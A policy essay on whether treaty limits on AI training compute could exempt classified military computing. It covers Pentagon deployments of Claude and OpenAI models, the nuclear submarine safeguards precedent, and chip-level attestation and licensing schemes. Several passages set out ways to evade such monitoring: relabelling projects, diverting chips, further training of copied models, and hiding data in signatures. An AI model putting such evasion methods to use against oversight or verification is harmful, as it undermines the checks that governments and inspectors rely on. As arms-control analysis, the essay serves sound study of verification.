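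It is unclear even whether the department has completely stopped using Claude. On 20 November, an interviewer asked Michael whether the department was using Claude at all. He replied that it was not using it for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the uses that Anthropic refuses, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer did not rule out other uses. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was deploying a newer Anthropic model called Mythos.

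The department needed more than seven months to remove one supplier's models from systems that it controlled and could search freely. Foreign inspectors would have far less access, but they would be looking for chips, and replacing Claude with ChatGPT does not require moving any. The episode is therefore a strong argument against defining an exemption by which models are used, but a much weaker one against defining it by which buildings the chips are in.

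Contractors made classified AI work harder to separate from commercial work. Hegseth at first announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but the formal designation was much narrower. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) sets out the company's position that the restriction applies only when customers use Claude as a direct part of a contract with the department. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that contractors may have to identify direct and indirect uses of Claude in government work, and that whether the restriction covers ordinary administration will vary from case to case (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). A missile manufacturer might use the same account to write guidance software and payroll letters. If American lawyers cannot say in advance which of these is defence work, a treaty should not rely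 on the distinction.

### Who runs the model and who sees its use

Anthropic supplied a finished model and had almost no part in running it. The department or its main contractor installed the model, and cloud companies and the department tested it. Claude Gov had a monitoring system that scored the risk of users' requests, but Anthropic could not see the scores or the requests, and the system could not block anything. The company also could not alter the model or shut it down. Its restrictions on use were contractual, and it had no technical means of enforcing them.

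The government first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but later dropped the claim that the company could tamper with a deployed model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the Washington appeals court still found a risk because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects, but the clearance did not let it see how the department used Claude. Getting the clearance took 18 months of vetting. One of its executives apparently asked a software vendor about the use of Claude in a particular operation, and Michael cited this as one sign of the company's hostility. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. Officials who reacted this badly to a question from a cleared American supplier would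 be unlikely to welcome questions from a foreign inspector.

OpenAI has a larger role, by its own account. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company describes a classified deployment with these features:

- The department uses the models only through the cloud, and OpenAI does not install them on drones or other equipment in the field.
- OpenAI runs the "safety stack", meaning the controls around the model. They include classifiers, which are programs that flag or block certain requests, and OpenAI can update them.
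- OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside government staff, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.
- The National Security Agency and the department's other intelligence agencies cannot use the service without a new agreement.

OpenAI claims this lets it independently verify that the department respects its limits, which include bans on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He was a competitor who had just lost the department's business, but OpenAI has published only extracts from the contract, which do not show how many requests its cleared staff can read or what they may tell colleagues without clearance.

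In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed an agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for the armed forces. The Intercept, a news site, sued the government for the contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents about the agreements, many of them heavily redacted. All four agreements provide for the company and the Pentagon to exchange information. One document covers OpenAI's deployment on classified networks, but the government had not yet released the equivalent documents for the other companies when the article was published.

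*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the department also wanted a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the phrase came from a draft and that the company rejected it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document containing the phrase was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. Either way, the request is evidence that the model on a secret network may differ from the one on sale, so an inspector who tested the public model could not assume that the military one behaved the same way.

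A treaty monitor might learn little about classified AI work from the companies involved. Anthropic knew very little about such work under its arrangement. Some OpenAI employees probably know a good deal, but their clearances forbid them to share it with foreigners. As a company's staff become more involved in classified work, more of its own offices and records become secret.

### What a monitor at the company would see

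A monitor with no security clearance who works at an AI or cloud company could visit the commercial data centres and read their training logs and sales records. What the monitor would learn about an agency's defence work depends on where that agency does its computing.

| Where the agency's work runs | What the monitor would see | What the monitor would not see |
|---|---|---|
| On dedicated chips in an isolated building | Orders for chips, unless these are secret too, and perhaps contracts for construction and power | What the chips are running, how busy they are, and whether someone has moved them elsewhere |
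| On commercial chips shared with other customers | The total amount of computing, every large training run, and the agency's account | The purpose of the agency's requests, unless the monitor can read them |
| On a classified network, with a copy of a commercially trained model | The original training run and the version that the company delivered | The agency's requests, the number of copies, and any further training |

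**Dedicated chips**, which run only classified work, are the easiest to separate from commercial computing. SIPRNet, the Defense Department's Secret network, and JWICS, its Top Secret network, have no connection to outside networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. A treaty could list the buildings that house such networks, and the monitor could use the supplier's delivery records to set an upper bound on how much computing power they contain.

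Shared chips are impossible to divide between military and civilian use, but they may not need to be divided. When a company runs a language model for many customers, its software processes their requests in batches, so a single H100 could be working on a naval officer's question about spare parts and a student's essay at the same time. But the Defense Department requires separate infrastructure for classified data, so shared chips should handle only unclassified work. Negotiators can therefore leave these chips out of any exemption and let inspectors check the whole data centre.

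Agencies might still object, fearing that monitoring of commercial work would let others infer details of their classified work. But a large run on shared chips would show up in total computing use regardless of who ordered it, and the company could withhold the names and requests of its government customers.

Company records would not reveal all military use. WIRED reported in October 2026 that a contractor working for Accenture had connected a personal Claude account to an unclassified Pentagon system, where Claude operated as an agent for about two months. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. If the report is accurate, Anthropic's records would probably have shown only a private customer writing software. Staff also have a reason to use commercial services. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four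 hours on government systems.

**A copied model** is the most reassuring arrangement for enforcing a cap on training, because the company does the largest share of the computing in a commercial data centre, where the monitor can measure it. The agency mainly needs chips for inference. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that a deployed Claude model does not change by itself and that Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it, so each new version would begin with a training run that the monitor could see.

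The agency could continue training its copy. The MIRI draft bans further training of an existing model if that training uses more than 10^23 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could perform in about 28 hours. The monitor at the company would see no sign of this training, and neither would the company if it had as little access as Anthropic did.

Special versions cause the opposite problem by bringing secrets into the commercial data centre. If a developer trains a model there for intelligence analysts, the training data may reveal what the analysts are looking for, and the agency will not want the monitor to see it. Under a cap on training, the developer could report the number of operations and withhold the data.

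Some models do not even leave a record of delivery. Nvidia, one of the eight companies in the May agreements, publishes models that anyone can download. An agency could copy one onto a classified network without telling Nvidia, so a monitor at the company would not know that the agency had it.

### How much hardware could be involved

No government publishes the number of AI chips it uses for classified work, but Amazon's plans give a rough limit for one supplier. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on data centres for US government customers. Construction was due to begin in 2026 and would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. At roughly 1,000 H100s per megawatt, the expansion could power about 1.3 million H100s.

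That figure is an upper bound on the number of H100s, and the number in classified use will be much lower. The expansion covers Amazon's Top Secret and Secret regions, but also GovCloud, which handles unclassified government data. Many of the servers will store files or run databases, and Amazon may not build everything it has announced. The expansion could still provide more computing power than that many H100s, because newer chips can do more arithmetic per watt.

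The table compares the two laboratory supercomputers with the announced expansion and with a hypothetical case in which a tenth of that expansion powers AI chips on secret networks. All times assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed.

| Hardware | Approximate number of H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venado | 2,560 | 4.5 days | 12 years |
| El Capitan | 44,000 | 6 hours | 9 months |
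| A tenth of Amazon's expansion | 130,000 | 2 hours | 3 months |
| All of Amazon's expansion (upper bound) | 1.3 million | 13 minutes | 9 days |

The imaginary country in earlier examples exempted 10,000 H100s. Less than 1% of Amazon's expansion would match that, and El Capitan already has more than four times that number. Even if the ban were set at 10^27 FLOP, a blanket exemption for American classified computing could soon cover enough hardware to exceed the limit within months.

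Known use is far below these capacities. Edwards reports that GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's AI platform for unclassified work, attracted more than 1.3 million users and tens of millions of prompts in its first five months. If there were 50 million prompts and each took 10,000 tokens to process, the platform would have handled about 3.3 billion tokens a day. About 40 H100s could do that with a 100-billion-parameter model at 10% of their peak speed.

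Agents could use much more computing power. Staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of them on GenAI.mil, and if 300,000 agents each used a million tokens a day, together they would need about 3,500 H100s. Comparable figures for the classified networks are not public.

### What is known about China

The evidence on China's military use of commercial AI is much thinner, and most of it comes from research papers, procurement notices and American accusations. In 2024, researchers at institutes linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) described building a model to answer questions about military intelligence by adapting Llama, which the American company Meta had released for anyone to download. The model had only 13 billion parameters, and the paper does not show that any unit used it in the field.

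Procurement notices from 2025 are stronger evidence of demand. Several PLA bodies asked for systems based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. A state-owned arms manufacturer also presented a military vehicle and said it used a DeepSeek model. Outsiders seldom learn, however, whether a supplier delivered what a notice requested or how well it worked. American officials have also accused DeepSeek and the technology company Alibaba of helping the Chinese military. Alibaba denies this, and the officials have not published enough evidence for others to judge.

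DeepSeek publishes its models, so the PLA can run copies on its own networks without the company's involvement. A monitor at DeepSeek might see the original training run but would learn nothing about those copies.

There is no reliable public count of the AI chips in Chinese military data centres, or of the commercial chips that the PLA rents. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages companies and the armed forces to share technology, and its 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to assist intelligence work. These give the state ways to use commercial data centres for defence, but they are not evidence of how often it does so. An American negotiator might conclude that every large Chinese data centre is potentially military, and a Chinese negotiator could cite Amazon and Oracle to conclude the same about the United States.

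The United States and China could exchange lists of the buildings they wanted to treat as secret. China could check the American list against company announcements, published contracts and court records, but the United States would have to rely mainly on its own intelligence to check the Chinese list.

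## How an exemption can become a loophole

A list of secret buildings limits an exemption only if the rules also limit what can go into those buildings. Suppose the United States and China exchanged such lists and agreed not to inspect the sites on them. Either government could then break the agreement by using its exemption more widely than the other had expected, without hiding any buildings.

### Four ways around the rules

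The easiest way to exploit an exemption is to relabel a civilian project as defence. A company plans a training run above the legal limit, the defence ministry signs a contract for the resulting model, and the company's data centre joins the exempt list. No chips have to move, and the ministry may not have to lie, since most frontier models have some military use. Inspectors could not check whether a project met a narrower definition of defence, so a cap on the total computing power of exempt sites would work better. The ministry would then have to give up an equal amount of exempt computing power to take over the company's project.

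A government could also move chips from monitored data centres into exempt ones. To prevent this, an agreement could combine a chip register, which lists each chip's owner and location, with a one-way transfer rule. Chips could move from exempt sites to monitored ones but not the reverse, and agencies would get new chips only from the factory, up to their cap. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations.

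Inspectors could use the register much as the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, accounts for uranium. Krawec explains that the IAEA feeds each facility's itemised lists into a "material balance evaluation", which compares them with its own measurements to detect losses. For chips, the sum would be:

chips that should be on site = opening stock + deliveries − removals

An exempt site that starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and sends out 1,500 should have 10,500. Inspectors could calculate this total from records at the gate, but nobody would go inside to check it against what is there, as a nuclear inspector would. The agency running the site might also claim that working chips had failed, order replacements and keep using the originals. If it falsely claimed that 5% of 10,000 chips failed each year, it would gain 500 extra chips annually, so the rules should require it to hand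 over the remains of any chip it replaces.

The exempt stock can also grow without anyone breaking a rule. If an agreement exempts 1% of a country's chips, and the country's total doubles every year, 10,000 exempt chips become 80,000 in three years. Capping the number of exempt chips is little better, because agencies can replace old chips with faster ones. The cap should therefore limit computing power, and negotiators would have to lower it as training methods improved. If countries had to give notice of changes, a rival could object before new chips arrived, instead of learning about them from satellite images of new cooling equipment.

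The hardest method to stop is for an agency to copy a lawfully made model into an exempt site and train it further there. A chip register cannot reveal this, because every chip is where it should be. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit for further training, 10^23 FLOP, in under three hours. Keeping exempt sites below this limit for a year would require capping them at about three H100s.

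A rule that models may enter exempt sites but not leave them could at least stop models trained there from spreading, so a company could not use a ministry's chips to train its next product. Inspectors could enforce the rule at the company, where any model without a declared training run would be suspicious, but they could do nothing about a banned model that stayed inside the exempt site.

### The submarine exemption

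The closest precedent is an exemption for submarine fuel. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), all but five member states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept IAEA "safeguards", the inspections and accounting that check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to make a bomb. The basic safeguards undertaking applies to material "in all peaceful nuclear activities" (quoted in InDepthNews, 2021). A submarine reactor is military, so its fuel falls outside that undertaking, but the treaty does not ban the fuel either.

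IAEA members dealt with this gap when they negotiated the standard safeguards agreement, known as INFCIRC/153, in a body called Committee 22. Because the NPT did not prohibit military uses other than explosives, they wrote a procedure for suspending safeguards on the material involved, according to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna. Italy and Germany were instrumental in getting it included, says Rauf (2025), in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*. The procedure is in paragraph 14, which sets these conditions:

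- The state tells the IAEA about the activity and confirms that it breaks no earlier promise to use the material only for peaceful purposes.
- The state promises not to make nuclear explosives from the material while safeguards are suspended.
- The state and the IAEA make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, when or in what circumstances safeguards will not apply.
- The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and of any exports.
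- Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.
- The IAEA's agreement covers only matters such as timing, procedures and reporting. It does not involve approving the military activity or learning classified information about it.

A compute agreement could borrow several of these conditions, including the advance notice, the running total and the rule for material that returns. But Paragraph 14 has no cap, so a state can withdraw any amount of uranium if it reports the amount and has an arrangement.

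Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, calls the result "somewhat problematic" (2021). The ban on nuclear weapons covers all of a state's nuclear material, but the IAEA may be unable to verify that submarine fuel has not gone into a weapon.

### Three countries in negotiations

Three countries are trying to conclude an arrangement under paragraph 14, but none has yet done so, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*, published in November 2026.

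Australia is furthest into the process. Under AUKUS, a 2021 pact, the United States and Britain are helping it acquire nuclear-powered, conventionally armed submarines. The IAEA held eleven technical meetings with the three countries between September 2021 and March 2023 (IAEA, 2023). In September 2026, the three countries said that Australia and the IAEA's staff had still not agreed on the arrangement, which would then go to the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors (FCDO, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026).

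Brazil is designing its own submarine and reactor. It has a safeguards agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and the inspection agency that Brazil and Argentina share. Article 13 of that agreement provides for "special procedures" when a state uses nuclear material to propel submarines or other vehicles, or to run prototypes. Brazil supplied preliminary information in May 2023, and the parties had met four more times by late 2024, according to IAEA (2024).

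The talks had no end date in March 2026, when the admiral in charge of the navy's nuclear development gave the interview in Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026). Brazilian officials fear that inspections would reveal sensitive details of the design. Some IAEA officials want Brazil to adopt the Additional Protocol, which would give inspectors wider access. The admiral opposes this and says that Brazil cannot make concessions that compromise its defence.

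Brazil is starting work on the submarine before the inspection rules are in place, although the vessel is unlikely to be ready before the late 2030s. A licence now allows construction of the pressure hull, according to Jornal do Comércio's *Licença permite construção de casco de pressão do primeiro submarino* (2026).

The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reported that South Korea asked to begin consultations in September 2026. The first technical meeting took place on 8 October. The country plans to use imported uranium enriched to no more than 20%, while weapons typically need more than 90%. A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that an arrangement is effectively a condition for getting the fuel, because Washington would not supply it if the talks with the IAEA went badly.

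A compute agreement could put similar pressure on countries that import their AI chips. It would have less influence over the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips, or over China, which is building its own chip industry.

### Whether paragraph 14 is a loophole

China is the most persistent critic of AUKUS. At the IAEA board meeting on 18 November 2026, its ambassador also objected to the South Korean talks, saying that the board and all member states should decide how the IAEA monitors the submarine fuel. The United States replied that the IAEA already has authority to negotiate, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*.

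Much of the critics' case concerns the kind of fuel. In a document that the IAEA circulated to its members, critics projected that the Australian submarines would need 4 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for 160 nuclear devices at 25 kilograms each. An earlier paper that the IAEA circulated put the amount at about two tonnes or more, so these figures are rough. It also noted that nobody has experience suspending safeguards in this way. Rauf, a former IAEA official, worries that inspectors would lose "continuity of knowledge", their unbroken record of where the material is. He also thinks the first arrangement will set a precedent for other states.

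Iran's government is already justifying keeping its enriched uranium by saying that it needs the material for nuclear-powered ships and submarines, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026). This is the nuclear version of relabelling, although Iran has no arrangement with the IAEA that would permit it. Philippe (2014) had listed Iran's interest in naval reactors among the concerns about paragraph 14. Before Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that the country had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors have hardly been back since, and the size of the stock is now uncertain.

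Defenders of AUKUS reply that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval reactors and that paragraph 14 exists to cover them. FCDO adds that the NPT permits transfers of uranium at any level of enrichment, as long as they are not for weapons and comply with the relevant safeguards. The three partners have also promised that the arrangement "will not remove nuclear material from IAEA oversight" (*Australia's naval nuclear propulsion*, 2024) and that inspectors will still check for diversion, misuse of facilities and undeclared material. Australia will receive its reactors as sealed units and has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, so it would find it very hard to turn the fuel into a bomb.

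Darwish (2024) also argues that AUKUS follows the established rules rather than exploiting a loophole, but describes naval propulsion as "largely unregulated". AUKUS's defenders have the better legal argument, but whether the exemption is safe depends on the terms of an arrangement that does not yet exist, and so far they have offered only promises about it.

Paragraph 14 left those terms for each state to negotiate with the IAEA later. If a compute agreement did the same, states would begin arguing over the exemption after they had all signed. Washington and Beijing, the governments such an agreement would need most, already disagree about who should approve the terms for submarines.

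*The Nonproliferation and Disarmament Challenges of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* suggests ways to narrow the exemption. States without nuclear weapons would give up highly enriched fuel, the rules would state exactly when safeguards stop and restart, and inspectors would make a few targeted checks in between. For computing, the equivalents would be a limit on the capability of exempt hardware, a record of every chip that enters or leaves, and occasional counts.

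### Where the comparison fails

Uranium fuel in a working submarine reactor cannot be in a bomb at the same time. Inspectors can measure the fuel before it goes into the submarine and after it comes out, and calculate how much the reactor should have used. A large shortfall would be evidence of diversion, even if the inspectors had seen nothing of the voyage.

Inspectors can count exempt chips, but the same chip can translate intercepted messages one week and train a banned model the next. A chip looks the same when it returns to a monitored site whatever it has computed, so an agency could return every chip on time and still keep a banned model it had trained on them.

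Paragraph 14 protects against lasting harm partly by restoring safeguards when the nuclear material comes back. An agreement cannot rely on the return of a model in the same way, because the agency could surrender one copy and keep another. A trained model is also ready to use, whereas a government that diverted submarine fuel would still need to extract the uranium and build a weapon, which would give other governments some time to respond.

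Chips wear out and fall behind newer ones, whereas weapons-grade uranium remains dangerous for far longer than any treaty is likely to last. This gives inspectors one advantage, because an exempt stock of chips that nobody could replenish would gradually lose its military value, though improvements in training methods would slow the decline.

### Telling exempt chips from hidden ones

An exemption also makes it harder to find chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. The imaginary country's 10,000 exempt chips would be only 0.3% of that last group.

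Knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is or what it is used for. Epoch AI identified the buildings that house roughly 15% of the total, or about 3 million chips, but it looked only for large sites. A government may also want to exempt some of the chips traced to cloud companies.

Suppose sales records show that a country has received a million chips, and inspectors have found 950,000 of them. If the country can keep the size of its exempt stock secret, it can say that the missing 50,000 are all at defence sites, and inspectors would not know whether 40,000 of them were in an undeclared data centre. If the country had declared an exempt total of 10,000, it would have to explain the other 40,000. Paragraph 14 requires a running total of this kind for uranium. A running total for chips would reveal the scale of a state's classified computing, but not the location or purpose of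 any site.

Inspectors with a right to see manufacturers' records would do better than Epoch AI, which had to rely on public information. New chips should be easier to track than old ones, because only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need and only one, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. But owners may have resold or moved many existing chips, and manufacturers' records would not show where those are now.

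### How suspicion can undo an agreement

An exemption can destroy an agreement even if nobody abuses it. Harack and colleagues compare states without verification to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. But suspicion can also ruin a deal between two states that would both prefer to comply. The invented values below show how good each outcome is for one such state.

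| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | 3 | −5 |
| State cheats | 2 | 1 |

The state gains most if both sides comply, and loses most if it complies while the rival cheats. If p is the chance that the rival complies, complying is the better choice when:

3p − 5(1 − p) > 2p + 1(1 − p)

This is true only if p is above 6/7, or about 86%. A state that sees a 10% chance of cheating will therefore keep to the agreement, but one that sees a 15% chance will cheat too.

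A single ambiguous satellite picture could lead a state to prepare a banned training run. Suppose an agency adds cooling equipment to an exempt site because it has more radio traffic to translate. A rival sees the equipment in the picture but cannot ask to inspect the site, so it assumes that a banned run may be under way and begins preparing one in an exempt site of its own. The first state's spies notice the preparations, which look like the cheating they had feared. Each government also has to consider whether the other suspects it, because a rival that expects cheating may cheat first.

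Baker describes three effects of weak verification: states have less fear of being caught, more reason to cheat before others do, and a better chance of getting away with it. An exemption has the same effects at the sites it covers, however good the monitoring is elsewhere.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, shows that such suspicion can last for decades. Ken Alibek, who helped run the secret Soviet weapons programme, later said he had believed that the Americans were hiding one too. The United States had ended its programme in 1969, but Alibek changed his mind only after visiting American sites in 1991. Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons anyway and found the suspicion convenient, but the convention gave them no way to test it.

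Capping the exempt stock makes an agreement less fragile, because a rival that cheats with only a few chips gains less. If the cap reduced the loss in the table from −5 to −1, a state would need to be only 67% confident that its rival will comply, instead of 86%. But both sides have to believe the count. A government that suspects its rival of having 40,000 chips at a site declared to hold 10,000 will act on the higher number.

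## Whether a military could safely run on monitored chips

A rival that doubts the declared number of chips at a secret site might be reassured by a reliable record of the chips' work, which hardware-enabled mechanisms could provide. But a defence ministry would then be running its most sensitive work on hardware that partly serves foreign inspectors, and it would want to know what else that hardware could do.

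### How a chip reports on its own use

The central part is a security processor, a small computer next to the AI chip or on the same piece of silicon. It holds a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but nobody can produce one without the private key. An attestation would typically work like this:

1. During production, the security processor creates its private key, and the manufacturer records the matching public key with the chip's serial number.
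2. When the chip starts, the security processor calculates a fingerprint of the chip's software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. An inspector sends a random number, so that the owner cannot answer with an old report.
4. The security processor signs the random number, the fingerprint and any claim about what the chip has run.
5. The inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.

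A chip can also restrict its own use through an operating licence, a signed file that names the chip and an expiry date. After that date, the security processor stops the chip until the owner supplies a new licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a chip might need a licence only for certain computations, such as those above a compute threshold. The owner must not be able to set the chip's clock back, so *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable real-time clock among the processor's requirements.

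Anyone who extracted the private key could sign false reports on an ordinary computer. The manufacturer would therefore seal the chip and its security processor in an enclosure that shows any attempt to open it. In Petrie and colleagues' design, sensors would also detect the attempt and trigger a circuit that wipes the key. The same circuit could permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The circuit would not be connected to the security processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely.

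### What a defence ministry would fear

The most serious fear is probably that a rival government could switch the chips off remotely. If it helps to issue operating licences, it can stop issuing them when a war begins. Longer licences would give the ministry time to find other chips, but would also let a cheat keep computing for longer. With 90-day licences, 10,000 H100s could keep working for up to three months after inspectors discovered a violation, long enough to perform nearly 8×10^25 FLOP. A licence that covered only large training runs would be easier to accept, because the ministry could still translate messages and analyse images without it.

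The ministry could also insist on chips that report but cannot restrict anything. Its rival could not switch them off, so it could respond to a violation only with outside pressure, such as sanctions or force. But the rival might still be able to stop the chips through firmware updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest blocking any chip that misses a regular update, perhaps every three months. If each update needed the rival's signature, the rival could disable the chips by withholding it. Petrie and colleagues also list, as a possible basic rule, "irrevocably allowed workloads", which would protect some uses from later restrictions, but only if the security processor recognised those uses correctly.

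A hidden flaw is harder to rule out. The designer of a security processor might leave a weakness and later use it to read data, forge reports or shut the chip down. Publishing the design would let both sides search for such weaknesses, and laboratories could take sample chips apart to confirm that they match the published design. Reviewers could still miss a subtle flaw. The US National Security Agency has long faced suspicion of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards, even though outside experts could read both.

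The added risk of monitored chips depends on whose chips a military already uses. A Chinese agency that runs American AI chips relies on a secret foreign design with or without a treaty, but the Pentagon would be giving a rival influence over hardware that American companies designed.

Chips could also reveal a site's location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the usual method, in which a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within one millisecond means that the chip is no more than 100 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET,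 a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

Location checks on the chips are too imprecise for aiming a missile, but a rival could search the area they reveal on satellite images for large cooling equipment. A defense ministry could refuse the checks and let inspectors confirm the site in person, but the inspectors would then have no warning if someone moved the chips between visits.

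The last fear is that the reports themselves could leak secrets. A fixed format and schedule would help, because a yes-or-no statement every Monday doesn't reveal which day the agency was busy. But the signature on the statement could carry hidden data. With some common signature methods, the processor picks a fresh random number each time, and a rigged processor could replace that number with 32 bytes of stolen data, enough for an encryption key. Other methods allow only one valid signature for each message, which prevents this. The agency would still have to trust that the processor had no other way to send data, such as small changes in its power use.

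### The dispute over the H20

Governments already have these worries about ordinary commercial chips. Nvidia made the H20, a less powerful AI chip, to sell in China under American export rules. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip, meaning hidden ways to access or control it. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features on exported chips, and claims by American experts that the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

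Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors giving anyone remote access or control. In August, its chief security officer also argued against adding kill switches to chips, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. Chinese officials reportedly urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip anyway, especially for government and national security work.

The regulator published no technical evidence, and Beijing had a commercial reason to steer buyers towards Chinese chips, so the dispute reveals little about the H20 itself. But it suggests that a government will readily suspect hardware from a rival's company, since Congress had only discussed a tracking requirement at the time. If a treaty required chips with a real reporting mechanism, Beijing would probably not accept a mechanism that an American company had designed alone.

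### A processor that neither side controls

The most developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues present in three reports for ARIA, a British government research funder. Its security processor, which they call a "guarantee processor", would sit between the AI chip and everything else, so that all data and instructions passed through it. The processors in a data centre would exchange signed records and combine them into a single claim, for instance that a model was trained with less than a certain number of FLOP. Inspectors would see the claim but not the exact number of FLOP.

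Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe several ways to make rival states trust the hardware:

- **Joint design.** Experts from both sides design the parts together and justify every choice to each other. Aarne and Petrie think this may be most necessary for the enclosure, because engineers have no reliable way to prove that a physical defence works.
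- **Duplicate processors.** Each bloc designs and makes its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and everything passes through both. The device might lock if their outputs differ. Each bloc could also make its own enclosure, one inside the other.
- **Exchanged enclosures.** Each bloc makes the enclosures for the other bloc's chips, so both have a reason to make them hard to open.

Duplicate processors would raise the cost, perhaps from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price. They would also prevent either bloc from forging a report by itself. But if the chip locks whenever the two processors disagree, either bloc can stop the chip by making its own processor give a wrong answer. A hidden timer could do this on a chosen date without any outside signal. Aarne and Petrie reject exchanged guarantee processors for a similar reason, since a deliberate flaw in the licensing function might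 let one bloc restrict the other's chips. They leave the engineering of duplicates for later work, so it is unclear whether anyone could remove this weakness from them.

Factories would need monitoring too. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking one finished device in every thousand for extensive testing, including detailed imaging of some of the chips. If a saboteur had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of picking at least one would be:

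1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

The chance is only about 3% for 32 devices, the number of H100s that could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. The factory would therefore also assign devices to customers at random, so that a saboteur could not direct the altered ones to a particular army. Defence ministries would have to give up the reserved supply chains they often prefer.

### What a secret site could show

Aarne and Petrie give the example of a biological laboratory that needs powerful chips to analyse dangerous data. The laboratory wants to show outsiders that it is not using the data to train a powerful AI model, but does not want to reveal the analysis. They think flexHEGs "could potentially" verify this, as long as other measures prevent anyone from taking the data elsewhere for processing.

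Another proposal is to use flexHEGs in military data centres, which could stay completely isolated except for sending out minimal statements of compliance. If these statements covered nearly all of a site's computing, a rival could infer that no large banned training run had happened there.

Monitored chips would fill an important gap in managed access, because their signed records would cover the whole period between inspectors' visits. Deleting a banned model would not remove it from those records.

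But the claim applies only to chips with the mechanism, so an agency could train the model at another site on older hardware. It also depends on software that can recognise training even when the owner tries to disguise it. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee processor can distinguish permitted uses from banned ones only if the computations differ. A search for weaknesses in a computer network looks the same whether the agency plans to fix them or exploit them. FlexHEGs could therefore support a cap on training at a secret site, but not most bans on particular military uses.

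Aarne and Petrie are much more doubtful about putting the mechanism in weapons, an idea they call "still quite speculative". A government that had only promised to verify its drones could stop verifying them at any moment, most likely at the start of a war. Built-in rules would be harder to abandon, but someone would first have to translate an arms control promise into something a chip can check. Aarne and Petrie note that it would be hard for a chip to detect even whether a drone was dropping packages or bombs. Soldiers might also replace the monitored chip with an unrestricted one. Preventing this would require a tight connection between the chip and the rest of the drone, and a rival would need a way to inspect that connection without learning how the weapon works.

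A data centre is an easier case, because the equipment stays in one place where inspectors can check the seals. If an agency had tampered with 32 of the 5,000 chips in a data centre, inspectors would have to examine about 350, chosen at random, for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 32.

### Reporting from an isolated network

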